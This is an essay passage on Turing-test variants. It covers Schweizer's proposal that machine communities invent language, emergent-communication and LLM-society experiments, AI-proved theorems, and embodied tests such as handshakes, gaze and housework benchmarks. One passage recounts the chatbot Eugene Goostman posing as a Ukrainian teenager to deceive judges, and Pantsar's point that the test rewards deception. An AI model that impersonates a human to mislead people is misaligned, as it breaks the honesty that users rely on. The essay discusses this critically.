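Schweizer's Martians and his planet of robots pass the test because he stipulates that they do. To find out whether a real type of machine would pass, someone would have to put a community of these machines into a world without human culture and wait. In the last footnote of his 2012 paper, Schweizer says he is not concerned with the practicalities. He notes that the evidence about our own type took tens of thousands of years to appear, so testers would "have to somehow collapse the timeframe". He suggests simulating communities of artificial agents and letting them evolve much faster than real time.

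### Running history faster

Simulating a 50,000-year history would take 500 years at 100 times real speed, and finishing in five years would require 10,000 times real speed. More computers would allow a bigger population or several separate histories at once, but they wouldn't remove the waiting within each history, because an agent can't answer a remark that another agent hasn't made yet.

Simulations of agent societies have so far been short. *Project Sid* (2024) placed between 10 and more than 1,000 AI agents in a shared game world. According to *Emergence World* (2026), the *Project Sid* simulation covered 12 days of game time in four hours. A day in the game lasts only 20 minutes, so the agents had only four hours to talk and act. The experiment in *Emergence World* ran for 15 days of real time.

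The objection Harnad would raise, that simulated robots are only symbols, matters less here than it did for T3, because the simulation only has to predict what real robots of the type would do, much as a simulated wing can show that a real one would stall. But the prediction is only as good as the simulated world. Our ancestors developed language in a world with predators, seasons and infants who needed years of care, and nobody knows which of these mattered. If a designer left out one that did, the simulated robots might not develop language, and the designer might wrongly conclude that real robots of the type wouldn't either.

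Aircraft designers can check their simulations in a wind tunnel. Nobody knows how to do the equivalent check here, which would be to simulate human beings before they had language and see whether they started to talk.

### What a run would have to specify

Schweizer's one firm rule is that the agents must start where our ancestors did before they had language. This excludes all current language models. It also excludes less obvious help, such as a ready-made alphabet or a reward for agreeing on names.

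The designers still have to decide how much to build into the agents. *Emerging Artificial Societies Through Learning* (2006) describes an early simulated society whose agents had genomes. The entries in an agent's genome included how much of its food it converted into energy, when it became an adult, and how much it wanted to interact with others, which was called "Socialness". Evolution presumably gave people a similar desire, so a designer could defend including it. But if that desire is part of why the agents talk, their designers have helped them do it.

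The population must be large and must also have births and deaths. Schweizer asks whether a type can sustain a linguistic culture as well as produce one, so a code that disappears with its inventors would not qualify.

Deciding what is comparable to human culture is harder, since another type of agent might have no interest in board games. A fairer standard would test what the agents can do with their signals and practices. For language, they might have to describe situations new to all of them, refer to things out of sight, and teach the system to newcomers. For culture, they might have to maintain practices that outlast their inventors and that later generations improve.

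Observers could check some of this without translating the agents' signals. They could show one agent where food is hidden, let it signal to a second, and see whether the second goes to the right place. They could then repeat the test with hiding places unlike any the agents had seen.

That leaves the question of when to stop.

### Success, failure and "not yet"

A robot can fail T3 at any moment, but no amount of good behaviour proves that it will never slip. In the Truly Total Turing Test, by contrast, a type passes permanently once a community of that type has developed a language and culture that meet the standard. Failure can never be proven, because a community that has been silent for a thousand years might start talking in the next thousand. The claim that a type *could* create a linguistic culture means only that it would do so at some time in some suitable world, and no finite run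 can rule that out.

This is a problem because Schweizer's 1998 argument requires a type of robot to pass the Truly Total Turing Test before individuals of that type can be judged by T2 or T3. Until its type passed, a robot's status would remain unresolved, however well it behaved and however long the testers waited.

The obvious fix is to add a time limit. A run can refute the claim "This type will start a language within 200 generations in this world." How much that tells us about the original claim, which has no time limit, depends on how quickly a capable type would start one. For the table, we assume for illustration that a capable population has the same chance of starting a language in every generation.

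| Chance of starting a language, per generation | Chance of silence after one run of 200 generations | Chance of silence in all of 100 separate runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 2% | practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 82% | practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% | 14% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.98% | 98% |

One silent run is good evidence against a quick starter but almost no evidence against a slow one. A hundred silent runs would be much stronger evidence, so extra computers would help. But someone who thinks the type is very slow can always cite the bottom row to explain the silence, and all hundred runs might share the same mistake in the simulated world.

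In simple cases, engineers could prove without waiting that a kind of robot lacks the required capacity. If a robot can send only ten different signals, one at a time, and neither it nor its listeners can remember earlier ones, its kind will never have more than ten messages. Nobody has a proof of that sort for anything as complicated as a robot that passes T3.

We might use human history to decide how long to wait, but humans took very different lengths of time to reach different achievements. *Homo sapiens* had not invented chess after 290,000 years, so a judge who required chess and stopped waiting then would have failed our species.

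Language can start much faster, at least among people living now. Most of the deaf children who developed a sign language in Nicaragua had grown up among hearing people and used home signs, gestures that a child and its family work out between them. At their new schools in Managua, teachers tried to teach them spoken Spanish and lip-reading, with little success. The children developed a shared system by signing to one another in the playground and on the bus. Younger children then learned it from the older ones and made it more systematic.

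Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek documented part of this change in *Science* in 2004. They asked signers to retell a cartoon in which a cat that has swallowed a bowling ball rolls down a steep street. Nicaraguans who could hear tended to show the rolling and the descent in a single movement when they gestured as they spoke, and the signers who had arrived at the schools first did the same more often than not. Signers who came later were more likely to make one sign for rolling and then another for going down. Separate signs are more useful because people can recombine them, for example to say that something rolled upwards.

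The Nicaraguan case suggests dividing Schweizer's test in two. If a type is supposed to match present-day human beings at starting a language, a time limit of several generations is generous, and repeated runs that produced no language would be strong evidence that it doesn't. For inventions like chess, the limit would have to be thousands of years, and failure to produce them early on would be very weak evidence against the type.

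However, the children did not start from nothing. They had schools, buses and relatives who gestured, and they lived in a city with an established culture. Their brains also came from ancestors who had used language for a very long time. Their case shows that people can have a language without inheriting one, but not that they could build a whole culture from nothing. Nobody has seen human beings pass the strict form of the Truly Total Turing Test either.

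### Machines that invent their own words

In the Talking Heads experiment, software agents travelled between cameras over the internet and played a guessing game. The cameras could turn and tilt, and each faced a whiteboard with geometric figures on it. The AI researcher Luc Steels and his colleagues ran the experiment in Antwerp from 27 June to 3 October 1999, and again in Cambridge and London in early 2000. *The Talking Heads experiment* (Steels, 2015) describes the game at length.

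In each round a speaker picks one figure and looks for a feature that distinguishes it from the others in view, such as being further to the left. It says its word for that feature, or makes one up if it has none. The hearer guesses which figure the speaker means. If the guess is wrong, the speaker indicates the right figure, so the hearer can learn the word. Both agents keep scores for their words. A word that works gains points, so the agents use it more often and competing words less often. A shared vocabulary can develop this way without any agent in charge, with invented words such as "fepi" and "xu".

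In one respect this is closer to Schweizer's test than most later work, because the agents started with no human words and connected their own words to things they saw through their cameras. But people had supplied the game, the scoring rule, the kinds of feature an agent could detect and a flat world where the agents could only name shapes. Steels left grammar mostly to later experiments. He also let members of the public log in and teach the agents new words. This improved the exhibition, but it would have disqualified the run as an instance of Schweizer's test.

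Many researchers have since replaced hand-written rules with neural networks. In a typical set-up, a sender network sees a target object and transmits a few arbitrary symbols, and a receiver network must pick the target out from other objects. Both get a reward when the receiver is right, and training makes them more likely to repeat what they did. They soon communicate well, but *From Signals to Structure* (2026) points out that their codes are often not compositional, meaning that the parts of a message don't have stable meanings that combine into the meaning of the whole. For ten colours and ten shapes, a compositional code needs 20 words, whereas a code without such parts needs 100 names and can't describe a new combination until it has a name.

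Satwik Kottur and colleagues found in 2017 that language-like structure may depend on restrictions imposed by experimenters. Two networks exchanged messages about 64 objects that differed in shape, colour and style. When the answering network had plenty of symbols, the pair solved the task with a code that did not work well for new objects. Their code became much more like a language after the researchers reduced that network's vocabulary and erased its memory between turns. People supplied the symbols, the objects and the restrictions that produced the structure.

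Another way to get structure is to make each generation learn from the last. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) describes this method, called iterated learning. It starts with random pairs of signals and meanings. A learner meets only some of the pairs, then teaches part of what it learned to the next learner. A syllable that means "red" appears in many examples, so it is more likely to survive than a special name for "red circle", which can vanish if one learner never hears it. *From Signals to Structure* cites a 2015 argument that structure emerges only when agents need both to be understood and to be easy to learn from. The Nicaraguan children seem to fit this pattern, since those who learned the system from others gave it more structure.

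These experiments make it harder to argue that neural networks cannot in principle originate anything with the structure of language, as in Schweizer's thought experiment. The results are still very far from a human language. The networks have a fixed list of topics, and they communicate because an experimenter rewards them for it. They don't ask questions out of curiosity or tell lies in these games.

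### Societies of language models

Language models can do all the things those small networks can't, but only because they start with human language. Putting thousands of them together can therefore show whether machines that already have a culture will add shared practices to it, but it doesn't carry out Schweizer's test.

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) tested this with a naming game. In the main version, 24 copies of the same model met in random pairs, and each chose one of ten letters. Both players gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent was given a record of its last five games but was not told that it belonged to a population. With three of the four models tested, the group settled on a single letter by about the fifteenth round,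 and with the fourth it took longer. Groups of 200 also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters.

When the whole alphabet was available, the population always settled on "A", because individual agents overwhelmingly preferred it from the start. With ten letters that did not include "A", populations still settled on some letters more often than others, even with models that had shown no significant preference when tested alone. The researchers also added agents that always used a rival letter. To overturn the convention, these agents had to make up between 2 and 67 per cent of the population, depending on the model and the letters.

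The experimenters supplied the letters, the payoffs and the instructions, but the models had already been trained. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, suspect that this training explains most of the agents' behaviour. They described the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled anything in social science. Most models identified it as a coordination game and said that a player should repeat a successful choice, and many predicted that the group would converge. The agents may therefore have been reproducing a textbook result learned in training.

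*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the collective preference for particular letters differs between models and is hard to trace to training data alone. This is a good answer about which letter wins, since the winner can't be predicted from a textbook, but Barrie and Törnberg are more convincing about how the agents reach agreement. In a two-letter version with one of the models, agents repeated a successful letter 99.4 per cent of the time and switched after a failure 97.3 per cent of the time, which is close to the textbook strategy.

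For Schweizer it hardly matters who is right, because the models read the rules in English, which people had taught them. Barrie and Törnberg think the problem may be intractable "without strict control over the training data". Schweizer starts from the extreme case of such control, in which the agents are allowed no human data at all.

Training on human language does not make models shape a new language as people do. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) compared 15 pairs of people with 15 pairs of language models, who learned an artificial language and then used it to communicate. The models learned it more easily and coordinated from the first round, but did not improve with practice. They also drifted towards longer labels and used the same label for different things more often. On average, 62 per cent of their labels were unique, against 84 per cent for people. This is a small piece of evidence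 that the type of system matters, as Schweizer says, even when both types start from human language.

The largest society so far is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in early 2026. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, put its membership at about 2.6 million. The agents post, comment and vote in topical forums much like those people use. Li and colleagues found very few signs that the agents were influencing one another. The average content of the posts soon stabilized, but individual agents hardly responded to feedback or to the agents they talked to. No lasting leaders emerged, and when agents referred to influential members of the community, they often made the references up.

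Li and colleagues blame the lack of a shared memory. *TerraLingua* (2026) supports that diagnosis with language-model agents that could make lasting artifacts in a simulated world. Under the right conditions, later agents built on earlier work and set up rules and institutions. The societies collapsed or stopped developing when ecological pressure, the limits on the agents' abilities and shared artifacts did not fit together.

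*TerraLingua* suggests that language models can build on one another's work in the right environment, so their failure to do so on Moltbook may be due to the setting as much as the agents. A failed run of Schweizer's test could likewise be due to the setting, even with a generous time limit. In the successful runs, though, the agents already had human ideas about rules and institutions, and the designers had set up conditions that encouraged them.

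### Original mathematics

Schweizer's complaint that a chess program's type had never originated a game is harder to extend to AI systems now that they prove theorems mathematicians had been unable to prove. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that the company's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, which had no earlier proof for them to copy. The conjecture is, roughly, that waves can focus very sharply only for brief moments, so they are focused much less sharply at a typical moment. Yang Liang (2026), reporting for the Chinese site DoNews, writes that the key to the proof was a newly constructed auxiliary equation.

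But people had already done most of the work surrounding the proof. Christopher Sogge posed the problem in 1991, and three mathematicians settled the two-dimensional case in 2019. People had also developed the idea of a proof and Lean, the language in which a computer checked this one. The same is true of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved in November by working with Claude. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, reports that the formal version has 17 million lines of Lean.

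Earlier in October OpenAI had released a large batch of other results, and the mathematician Roman Sauer's reaction to them shows how a solution can be original and still build on earlier work. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer describes a trick he had used several times, which replaces a geometric space with an object from a distant branch of mathematics. He found this trick, and two papers based on it, in the model's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions deeply creative and said he was stunned.

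Human mathematicians also borrow tricks and work on problems that others have posed, so the borrowing does not make the model's proofs less of an achievement. But it does mean that the proofs show only that a machine can extend an existing practice, sometimes better than the people who created it, while Schweizer asks whether machines of that type could have started one.

Kasirzadeh (2026), in *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, distinguishes two models of how mathematics advances. On what she calls the checklist model, it advances when someone proves an item on a list of major problems. On her "generative encounter" model, it is open-ended, and its direction depends partly on human purposes and experience. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and released results on 372 of them, most of them full solutions.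 This is an impressive result on the checklist model, but people wrote the checklist. To satisfy Schweizer, a community of machines would have to come up with the list, and before that with the idea that such problems are worth solving.

A candidate would also have to understand its own results. OpenAI calls its later manuscripts "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. For these results, at least, the community that turns proofs into shared knowledge is still mostly human.

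The proofs remove one reason to doubt that AI systems could invent mathematics from scratch, since a type of system that could add nothing to the mathematics it inherited would be a poor candidate. Researchers could learn more by training a population of models only on texts from before the invention of calculus and seeing whether it developed anything similar. They might then move the cut-off back to before algebra. Each step would test whether the models could originate something specific, and a failure would be easier to interpret than if models that started with no culture at all produced nothing. But there are fewer texts from earlier periods, and a language model needs an enormous amount of writing to learn from. The final step would remove language itself, so engineers would need machines that can learn without it.

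## Later tests of embodied cognition

Nobody has yet given a robot Harnad's full test, because no robot can do more than a small part of what people do. Researchers have instead worked with parts of it, ranging from a single handshake to a list of household chores. These partial tests differ in who or what decides whether the machine has succeeded. Some of the researchers cite Harnad, while others start from Turing and arrive at similar tests. Schweizer's test is much harder to divide into parts and has had few successors, if any.

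### Versions that use Harnad's name for the test

Many students of AI meet the Total Turing Test in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook. In older editions, the interrogator tests the candidate's perception over a video link and can pass it objects "through the hatch". In the 2020 edition, the candidate must interact with objects and people in the real world. This is closer to Harnad's version, though neither passage mentions him. Russell and Norvig use the test mostly to explain why AI has the subfields it has. Passing T2 requires work on language, knowledge, reasoning and learning, and passing the total version also requires work on vision and robotics.

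The Loebner Prize, which Harnad dismissed as scientifically trivial, came closer to staging a version of his test. By 1998 it offered $2,000 a year for the best program, $25,000 for passing the text-only test, and $100,000 for passing one that also included sound and vision. Its founder, Hugh Loebner, had added the audio-visual condition after critics called the contest shallow, but nobody had worked out what it should involve. In *The Total Turing Test and the Loebner Prize* (1998), Powers treated this condition as a version of Harnad's test and proposed a round of "show and tell". The judge would hand the candidate an object, and the candidate would examine it with whatever senses and limbs it had and then discuss it.

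This format is fairer to disabled people than Harnad's advice to model the normal case first. A deaf person handed a CD player can say she is deaf and still explain what the player is for. The organisers also hoped to include a disabled judge or human contestant each year. Half the judges were to be experts in AI, and only programs that had fooled half the panel in writing could enter the audio-visual round. Powers reported no trial, and the contest ended around 2020 without anyone winning either of the two larger prizes.

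Powers also derived a prediction about timing from Harnad's conjecture about language and the body. If Harnad was right, the first program to pass T2 should also be able to pass T3; otherwise, some years would probably separate the two. Jones and Bergen's results favour a gap of years, since no robot was near T3 when GPT-4.5 passed the three-party text test. But GPT-4.5 did not face the half-expert panel Powers had in mind.

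A current language model with a camera and a voice could probably handle a good deal of show and tell, since much of the exercise is still conversation. The candidate never has to leave the table or use the object.

Michael Zillich, a roboticist in Vienna, wanted a test of action that different laboratories could repeat. In the 2012 volume edited by Müller and Ayesh, he complains that nobody can say which robot is smartest, one that flips pancakes, one that fetches beer or one that plays pool. Their makers choose conditions that suit them and dismantle the set-up afterwards. Competitions are only a limited help because the rules keep changing and the results depend partly on each team's money and leadership.

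Zillich proposes comparing the robot with a person who operates the same robot by remote control. The operator gets only the robot's sensor data, which might come from just a laser range finder and a bumper. An interrogator assigns tasks, such as fetching an item or following someone, and makes them harder with loose cables, glass doors or people who refuse to move. If the interrogator cannot tell whether the robot or the operator is in control, the robot counts as intelligent at that task. A separate score records how often the robot succeeds. Most testing would take place in a realistic simulation, with an annual contest in a physical copy of the simulated rooms.

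The remote operator solves a problem that Harnad left open. Both contestants have the same body, so judges don't have to ignore a metal face, and any difference they notice must come from how the robot behaves. But the operator no longer performs as people normally do. An operator finding a kitchen with a range finder will blunder about, and a robot may match her only because she can't use most of her senses.

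Zillich also drops Harnad's requirement that a robot be able to do everything a person can, because engineers design robots for particular jobs. He accepts that the better robot vacuum cleaners of the time would then count as intelligent at cleaning, because they cleaned about as well as one steered by a person. This is a reasonable pragmatic definition for engineers, which is how he intends it, but almost nobody would take it as evidence that a vacuum cleaner has a mind. Like Powers, he reported no trial, and the scores in his example are for a fictional robot.

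### Handshakes and a crank

Experimenters have had more success with tests of one bodily ability. In 2010 Amir Karniel and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel proposed testing a machine's handshake. They thought an ultimate test of "motor intelligence" would require a humanoid robot whose movements nobody could tell from a person's, which is roughly the physical half of T3. People make too many kinds of movement to test them all, so the researchers chose the handshake, in which both parties act on each other and feel the result.

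In Nautilus' *Man or Machine?*, Karniel described a later experiment with Ilana Nisky and Guy Avraham. An interrogator and a second person each held a stylus attached to a small robotic arm, which could transmit the movements of one hand to the other as forces. The interrogator felt two handshakes in a row and said which was more human. In the simplest version, one handshake came from the person and the other from a program. The program's grade was twice the proportion of trials in which the interrogator chose it, up to a maximum of 1, which meant that the interrogator could do no better than guess. If the interrogator chose the program in 20 of 80 trials, for example, its grade was 0.5.

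Fifteen pairs of volunteers tested three simple programs. One behaved like a spring, and another like a spring with a damper, which resists fast movement. The third moved up and down in a mixture of slow rhythms, whatever the interrogator's hand was doing. Five pairs compared the programs with a human handshake. The interrogators almost always picked out the person, so the grades were all too close to zero to show which program was best.

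The researchers also ran two harder versions. With five more pairs they blended each program's forces with those of a real hand, and with the last five they added noise to the human handshake. The plain spring ranked lowest in both versions, but the program that ignored its partner ranked highest in the blended version and the spring with a damper ranked highest in the noisy one. A program that ignores its partner may do well in a blend because the person supplies what it lacks, so a high grade there doesn't show that it would feel human by itself. The laboratory's page, *A Turing like Handshake Test*, describes a comparison of three other models, in which one that used machine learning and one called tit-for-tat felt the most human.

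People are easier to fool when they have nothing to compare. *Calming Effects of Touch in Human, Animal, and Robotic Interaction*, a review of research on touch, describes an experiment by Kyle Reed and Michael Peshkin in which participants turned a two-handled crank to reach a target. A confederate was present, but a hidden motor did the partner's share of the work. Ten of the eleven participants thought they were working with a person. They had good reason to expect one, whereas Karniel's interrogators knew that one of each pair of handshakes might come from a machine. Harnad did not think it critical whether the judges in T3 know that the candidate may be a robot. These results suggest that this knowledge matters a lot, at least in short tests.

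### Gaze, timing and mirrored movement

In *A Non-Verbal Turing Test* (2011), Pfeiffer, Timmermans and colleagues examined the judges' expectations directly. They had 128 volunteers in Cologne interact with a virtual face that responded to their eye movements. In each round, the participant looked six times from the face to one of two squares, and each time the face looked at either the same square or the other one. Participants then said whether a person in the same room or a computer program had been moving the eyes. The person was a decoy, and the program always moved the eyes, following the participant's gaze between zero and six times per round.

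Participants' judgments of whether the partner was human depended on what the experimenters had said about this person. When participants thought he knew nothing of their task, they were more likely to call the partner human the more often it followed their gaze. When they thought he was trying to help them, they took it as a sign of a person if the partner followed their gaze every time or looked the other way every time. When they thought he was trying to trick them, how often the partner followed their gaze made no significant difference.

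The first two patterns also appeared when other participants had to add up numbers during the task. Pfeiffer and colleagues take this to show that the judgments were largely automatic. But quite a few participants said they had counted how often the eyes followed or avoided theirs, which looks more like a deliberate strategy.

The experiment could not show how well people tell a person from a program, since no person ever moved the eyes. It matters for T3 because judges with different beliefs reached different verdicts on the same behaviour. Whether a candidate is indistinguishable therefore depends on its judges as well as on the candidate. Harnad's lifetime of testing would reduce this problem, because long-time friends would have had time to correct their first assumptions.

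In a 2022 experiment published in *Science Robotics*, Francesca Ciardo, Davide De Tommaso and Agnieszka Wykowska tested whether people could tell if a human or a program was controlling a robot. Participants worked in pairs. One sat beside iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, and shared a button-pressing task with it. The robot's presses were controlled sometimes by the other participant, in a different room, and sometimes by a program. The program's response times varied about as widely as a person's but were distributed differently. Participants recognised the human controller more often than chance would predict, but they could not reliably tell when the program was in control. Slight variation in timing makes a machine much harder to spot than one that always responds after the same interval.

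Larger movements give judges more evidence. *A dual recurrent neural network model of human-like motion for artificial agents* reports a mirror game in virtual reality, in which one partner leads and the other copies the movement. Participants correctly identified their partner as a person or a program in about 74 per cent of interactions. Two were never wrong, while six were wrong more often than right. The researchers suspect that participants recognised the program because it could not sustain rapid changes of speed.

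In *A Minimal Turing Test*, Barone, Bedia and Gomila (2020) propose that we sense another person when, within a very short time, our movements and theirs seem to depend on each other. This fits the preference for eyes that respond consistently, and it suggests why a slow reaction in the mirror game would arouse suspicion. It does not explain why a handshake that ignored its partner could win one of Karniel's comparisons, although that handshake was blended with one from a real hand that did respond.

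### Testing the robot instead of the judge

Butz, Hafner and Lanillos (2026), in *Building a robotic self*, object that Turing's test measures how human a machine seems to people, not how intelligent it is. They say the same of versions that use movement instead of words. The gaze experiment supports their objection, since the verdicts changed with the cover story. They are interested in what they call a minimal self, a robot's ability to work out which body is its own and which events it has caused, and suggest borrowing tests for it from research on people and animals.

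One later test of embodied cognition is the mirror test, in which an experimenter secretly marks an animal's face and watches whether the animal uses a mirror to find the mark on itself. A robot has reproduced this behaviour. It had learned what its face looked like and how to touch it, so a sticker on its face caused a large prediction error, which triggered a reaching movement.

A second test is still only a proposal. A screen shows the robot three arms, two of them fake, and a hammer appears above one. The robot has only a poor sense of where its own arm is. It should raise a finger, see which arm on the screen does the same, and pull its arm away only if the hammer is above that one. The robot has to decide for itself to gather this information, so the test is harder to pass with a single prepared reaction.

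In both tests, an observer can check what the robot does without deciding whether it seems human. They have the usual weakness of partial tests, since engineers who know about the sticker can build a robot to reach for stickers. Butz and colleagues would therefore be more impressed by one model that could handle the whole range of such experiments. They do not claim that a robot with a minimal self would feel anything.

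### Starting with animals

The best-known recent proposal, made by Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023) in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, is an "embodied Turing test" for each species, which compares models with animals instead of people. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. A model, either a robot or a simulation, passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from the real animal's. In 2023 they judged that no AI system was close to passing. They suggest working up from worms and flies through fish and rodents to primates, and comparing the models with detailed recordings of how the animals move. Measurements would then replace much of the interrogator's judgement.

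Bringsjord and his colleagues had described a robot rat's version of T3 in 2000, and Harnad had suggested a hierarchy of tests for each species in 2001. Zador and colleagues cite neither. They do acknowledge other earlier ideas, including Rodney Brooks's work on robots without internal models of the world and a 2016 article by Charles Ortiz. They also differ from Harnad over simulation, because he would say that a simulated beaver does not build anything.

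Their main argument for starting with animals is that perception and movement have been evolving for more than 500 million years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and relies on those older abilities. So matching animals should be most of the work of building general intelligence, and the remaining step to human intelligence should be comparatively small.

This argument, like Harnad's argument from evolution, is a doubtful guide to what engineers will find difficult, since machines learned to converse before any could build a nest. It may still be right about how an animal's mind develops, or about a machine that has no human text to learn from.

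Zador and colleagues also answer the objection that aircraft designers did not need to copy birds. Aircraft are faster than birds and carry far more, but nobody expects them to fly through dense forest and land gently on a branch. Engineers who wanted that would have to study birds closely. Similarly, a machine that beats everyone at chess may be unable to fetch the chess set from a shelf and lay out the pieces. The reply works if engineers want animal abilities, but it does not show that every useful machine needs them.

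### Furniture and housework

Ortiz proposed a "physically embodied" Turing test. He thought Turing had left out perception and action, and that researchers in those fields had lost touch with those working on language and reasoning, so he wanted one contest that required all four. Robots would build things, such as furniture from instructions and diagrams, and talk about what they were doing. Like T3, the test combines words with action, but it covers only one kind of work, and a robot could do well without seeming at all human.

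In 2025 Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at the chip company Nvidia, described a "Physical Turing Test" in a talk. In it, you give a party on Sunday and leave the house in a mess. When you come home on Monday evening, someone has tidied up and laid out a candlelit dinner, and you cannot tell whether a person or a machine did it. The judge sees only the result, so a robot that crawled along the ceiling could pass if it put the plates in the right places. In T3, how the candidate does things also matters.

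No robot was close to this at the end of 2025. In that year's BEHAVIOR Challenge, led by researchers at Stanford University, entrants had to control a simulated robot through 50 household tasks. The organisers supplied 10,000 demonstrations, recorded by people operating the robot remotely. The winning team scored 26 per cent, including credit for unfinished tasks. That was far below what language models had achieved in conversation by then, though robots are improving quickly and the best systems of late 2026 may do considerably better.

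### A community as the judge

*Intelligence is not deception* (Pantsar, 2025) proposes a test that is long and unannounced, like Harnad's, but does not require the machine to have a body. Pantsar thinks researchers ignore reports of machines passing the Turing test largely because the test rewards deception. For example, the chatbot Eugene Goostman persuaded a third of the judges at a 2014 event that it was human. It posed as a thirteen-year-old boy from Ukraine, which gave the judges an excuse for its odd answers.

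In Pantsar's community-based intelligence test, or CBIT, an AI system joins an existing group of people, such as a community of mathematicians. The members do not know that a machine has joined them or that they are taking part in a test. After enough contact, someone asks them whether they recognised it as a computer. The organisers still have to hide what the system is, but its developers should try to build a useful mathematician rather than a convincing human.

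Pantsar cites Harnad's 1991 paper and calls the Total Turing Test needlessly limiting, because only a robot that can move about could pass it. Yet Pantsar's own test, CBIT, has a lot in common with the robot Harnad described in 1986, which lived among people for years before they learned it was a robot. The main difference is that Pantsar's community can restrict itself to one subject and communicate in writing.

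Under that restriction, a system that sent its colleagues solutions to several hundred open problems in a month would fail the test, because everyone would guess that no person could have done it. The test would therefore overlook an intelligent machine, which Pantsar wants to avoid.

Pantsar's CBIT and Schweizer's proposal both involve a community, but in CBIT a community of people judges a newcomer to a practice that people created, whereas in Schweizer's proposal a community of machines must itself pass the test. A machine that mathematicians accepted for decades would pass CBIT without providing any evidence that its kind could have invented mathematics.

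### What a list of tasks leaves out

The table compares the main proposals.

| Proposal | What the machine must do | Who or what judges | Result | Relation to Harnad and Schweizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powers | Examine an object and discuss it | A panel, half of them AI experts | No trial reported | Cites Harnad |
| Zillich | Carry out a task as a remote operator would | An interrogator who adds obstacles | No trial reported | Cites Harnad |
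| Karniel's handshake test | Shake hands | The person whose hand it shakes | In direct comparison, judges nearly always found the person | Starts from Turing |
| Pfeiffer and colleagues | Respond to someone's gaze | The person looking at it | Verdicts depended on what judges believed | Cites Turing but neither Harnad nor Schweizer |
| Ciardo and colleagues | Press buttons with human-like timing | The person beside the robot | The program passed | A nonverbal form of Turing's test |
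| Ortiz | Build things and talk about the work | Scores for the work and the explanations | Proposal only | Resembles T3 |
| Zador and colleagues | Behave like a particular animal | Comparison with recordings of the animal | None close to passing in 2023 | Cites neither, but resembles Harnad's tests for other species |
| Fan | Clean a house and make dinner | The person who comes home | Proposal only | Resembles one part of T3 |
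| BEHAVIOR Challenge | Complete 50 simulated chores | A scoring program | 26% for the winner in 2025 | A task benchmark, with no human comparison |
| Pantsar | Take part in a human community | The community's members | Proposal only | Cites Harnad; reverses the community's role in Schweizer's test |

Harnad's influence is clearest among writers who wanted a reason to go beyond text. The experiments on gaze and handshakes grew out of research on social behaviour and motor control, and would probably have been much the same without him. Evidence of Schweizer's influence is harder to find. Zillich cites Harnad but not Schweizer, although Schweizer has a paper in the same volume.

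Turning "everything people can do" into a list gives researchers a test they can finish, repeat and use to compare machines, but it also lets engineers prepare for the tasks. That weakens Harnad's convergence argument, because far more mechanisms could handle 50 chores that engineers have had a year to practise than could do everything people do. Zillich keeps some of the variety by letting the interrogator put unexpected things in the robot's way.

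A list of tasks also shows little about how well a machine can combine them. Someone making dinner may have to answer the door, notice that a child has picked up a knife and remember the pan on the stove. Daniel Hromada, in the volume edited by Müller and Ayesh, proposed separate Turing tests for nine types of intelligence, including emotional, musical and spatial intelligence. He reserved his highest label for a machine that had passed every known test and every combination of them. The nine types alone have 511 possible combinations (2^9 − 1), counting each type by itself. If researchers later accepted a new test and the machine failed it, the machine would lose the label until it could pass. This rule is impractical, but it keeps the testing open-ended, which is close to what Harnad intended.

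Average scores also don't measure how long a robot can go without making a mistake no person would make. Suppose it makes one in only one of every thousand chores. It would score almost perfectly on a benchmark. At 50 chores a day, and if the mistakes are independent, it has a 95 per cent chance of getting through a day without one, but only about a 22 per cent chance of getting through a month and roughly a 1 in 85 million chance of getting through a year. Friends might overlook a few oddities, but a robot that had to live among them for decades would need to be far more reliable than any list of 50 tasks could show.

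The choice of tasks also matters. The Stanford researchers drew up the larger list behind their challenge by asking people what they would like a robot to do for them. People mostly wanted help with tedious jobs such as scrubbing floors, and had little interest in having a robot play games in their place. Asking people is a sensible way to decide what to build, but it leaves out much of what they do with one another, including the games whose invention Schweizer counts as evidence that humans as a type are intelligent.
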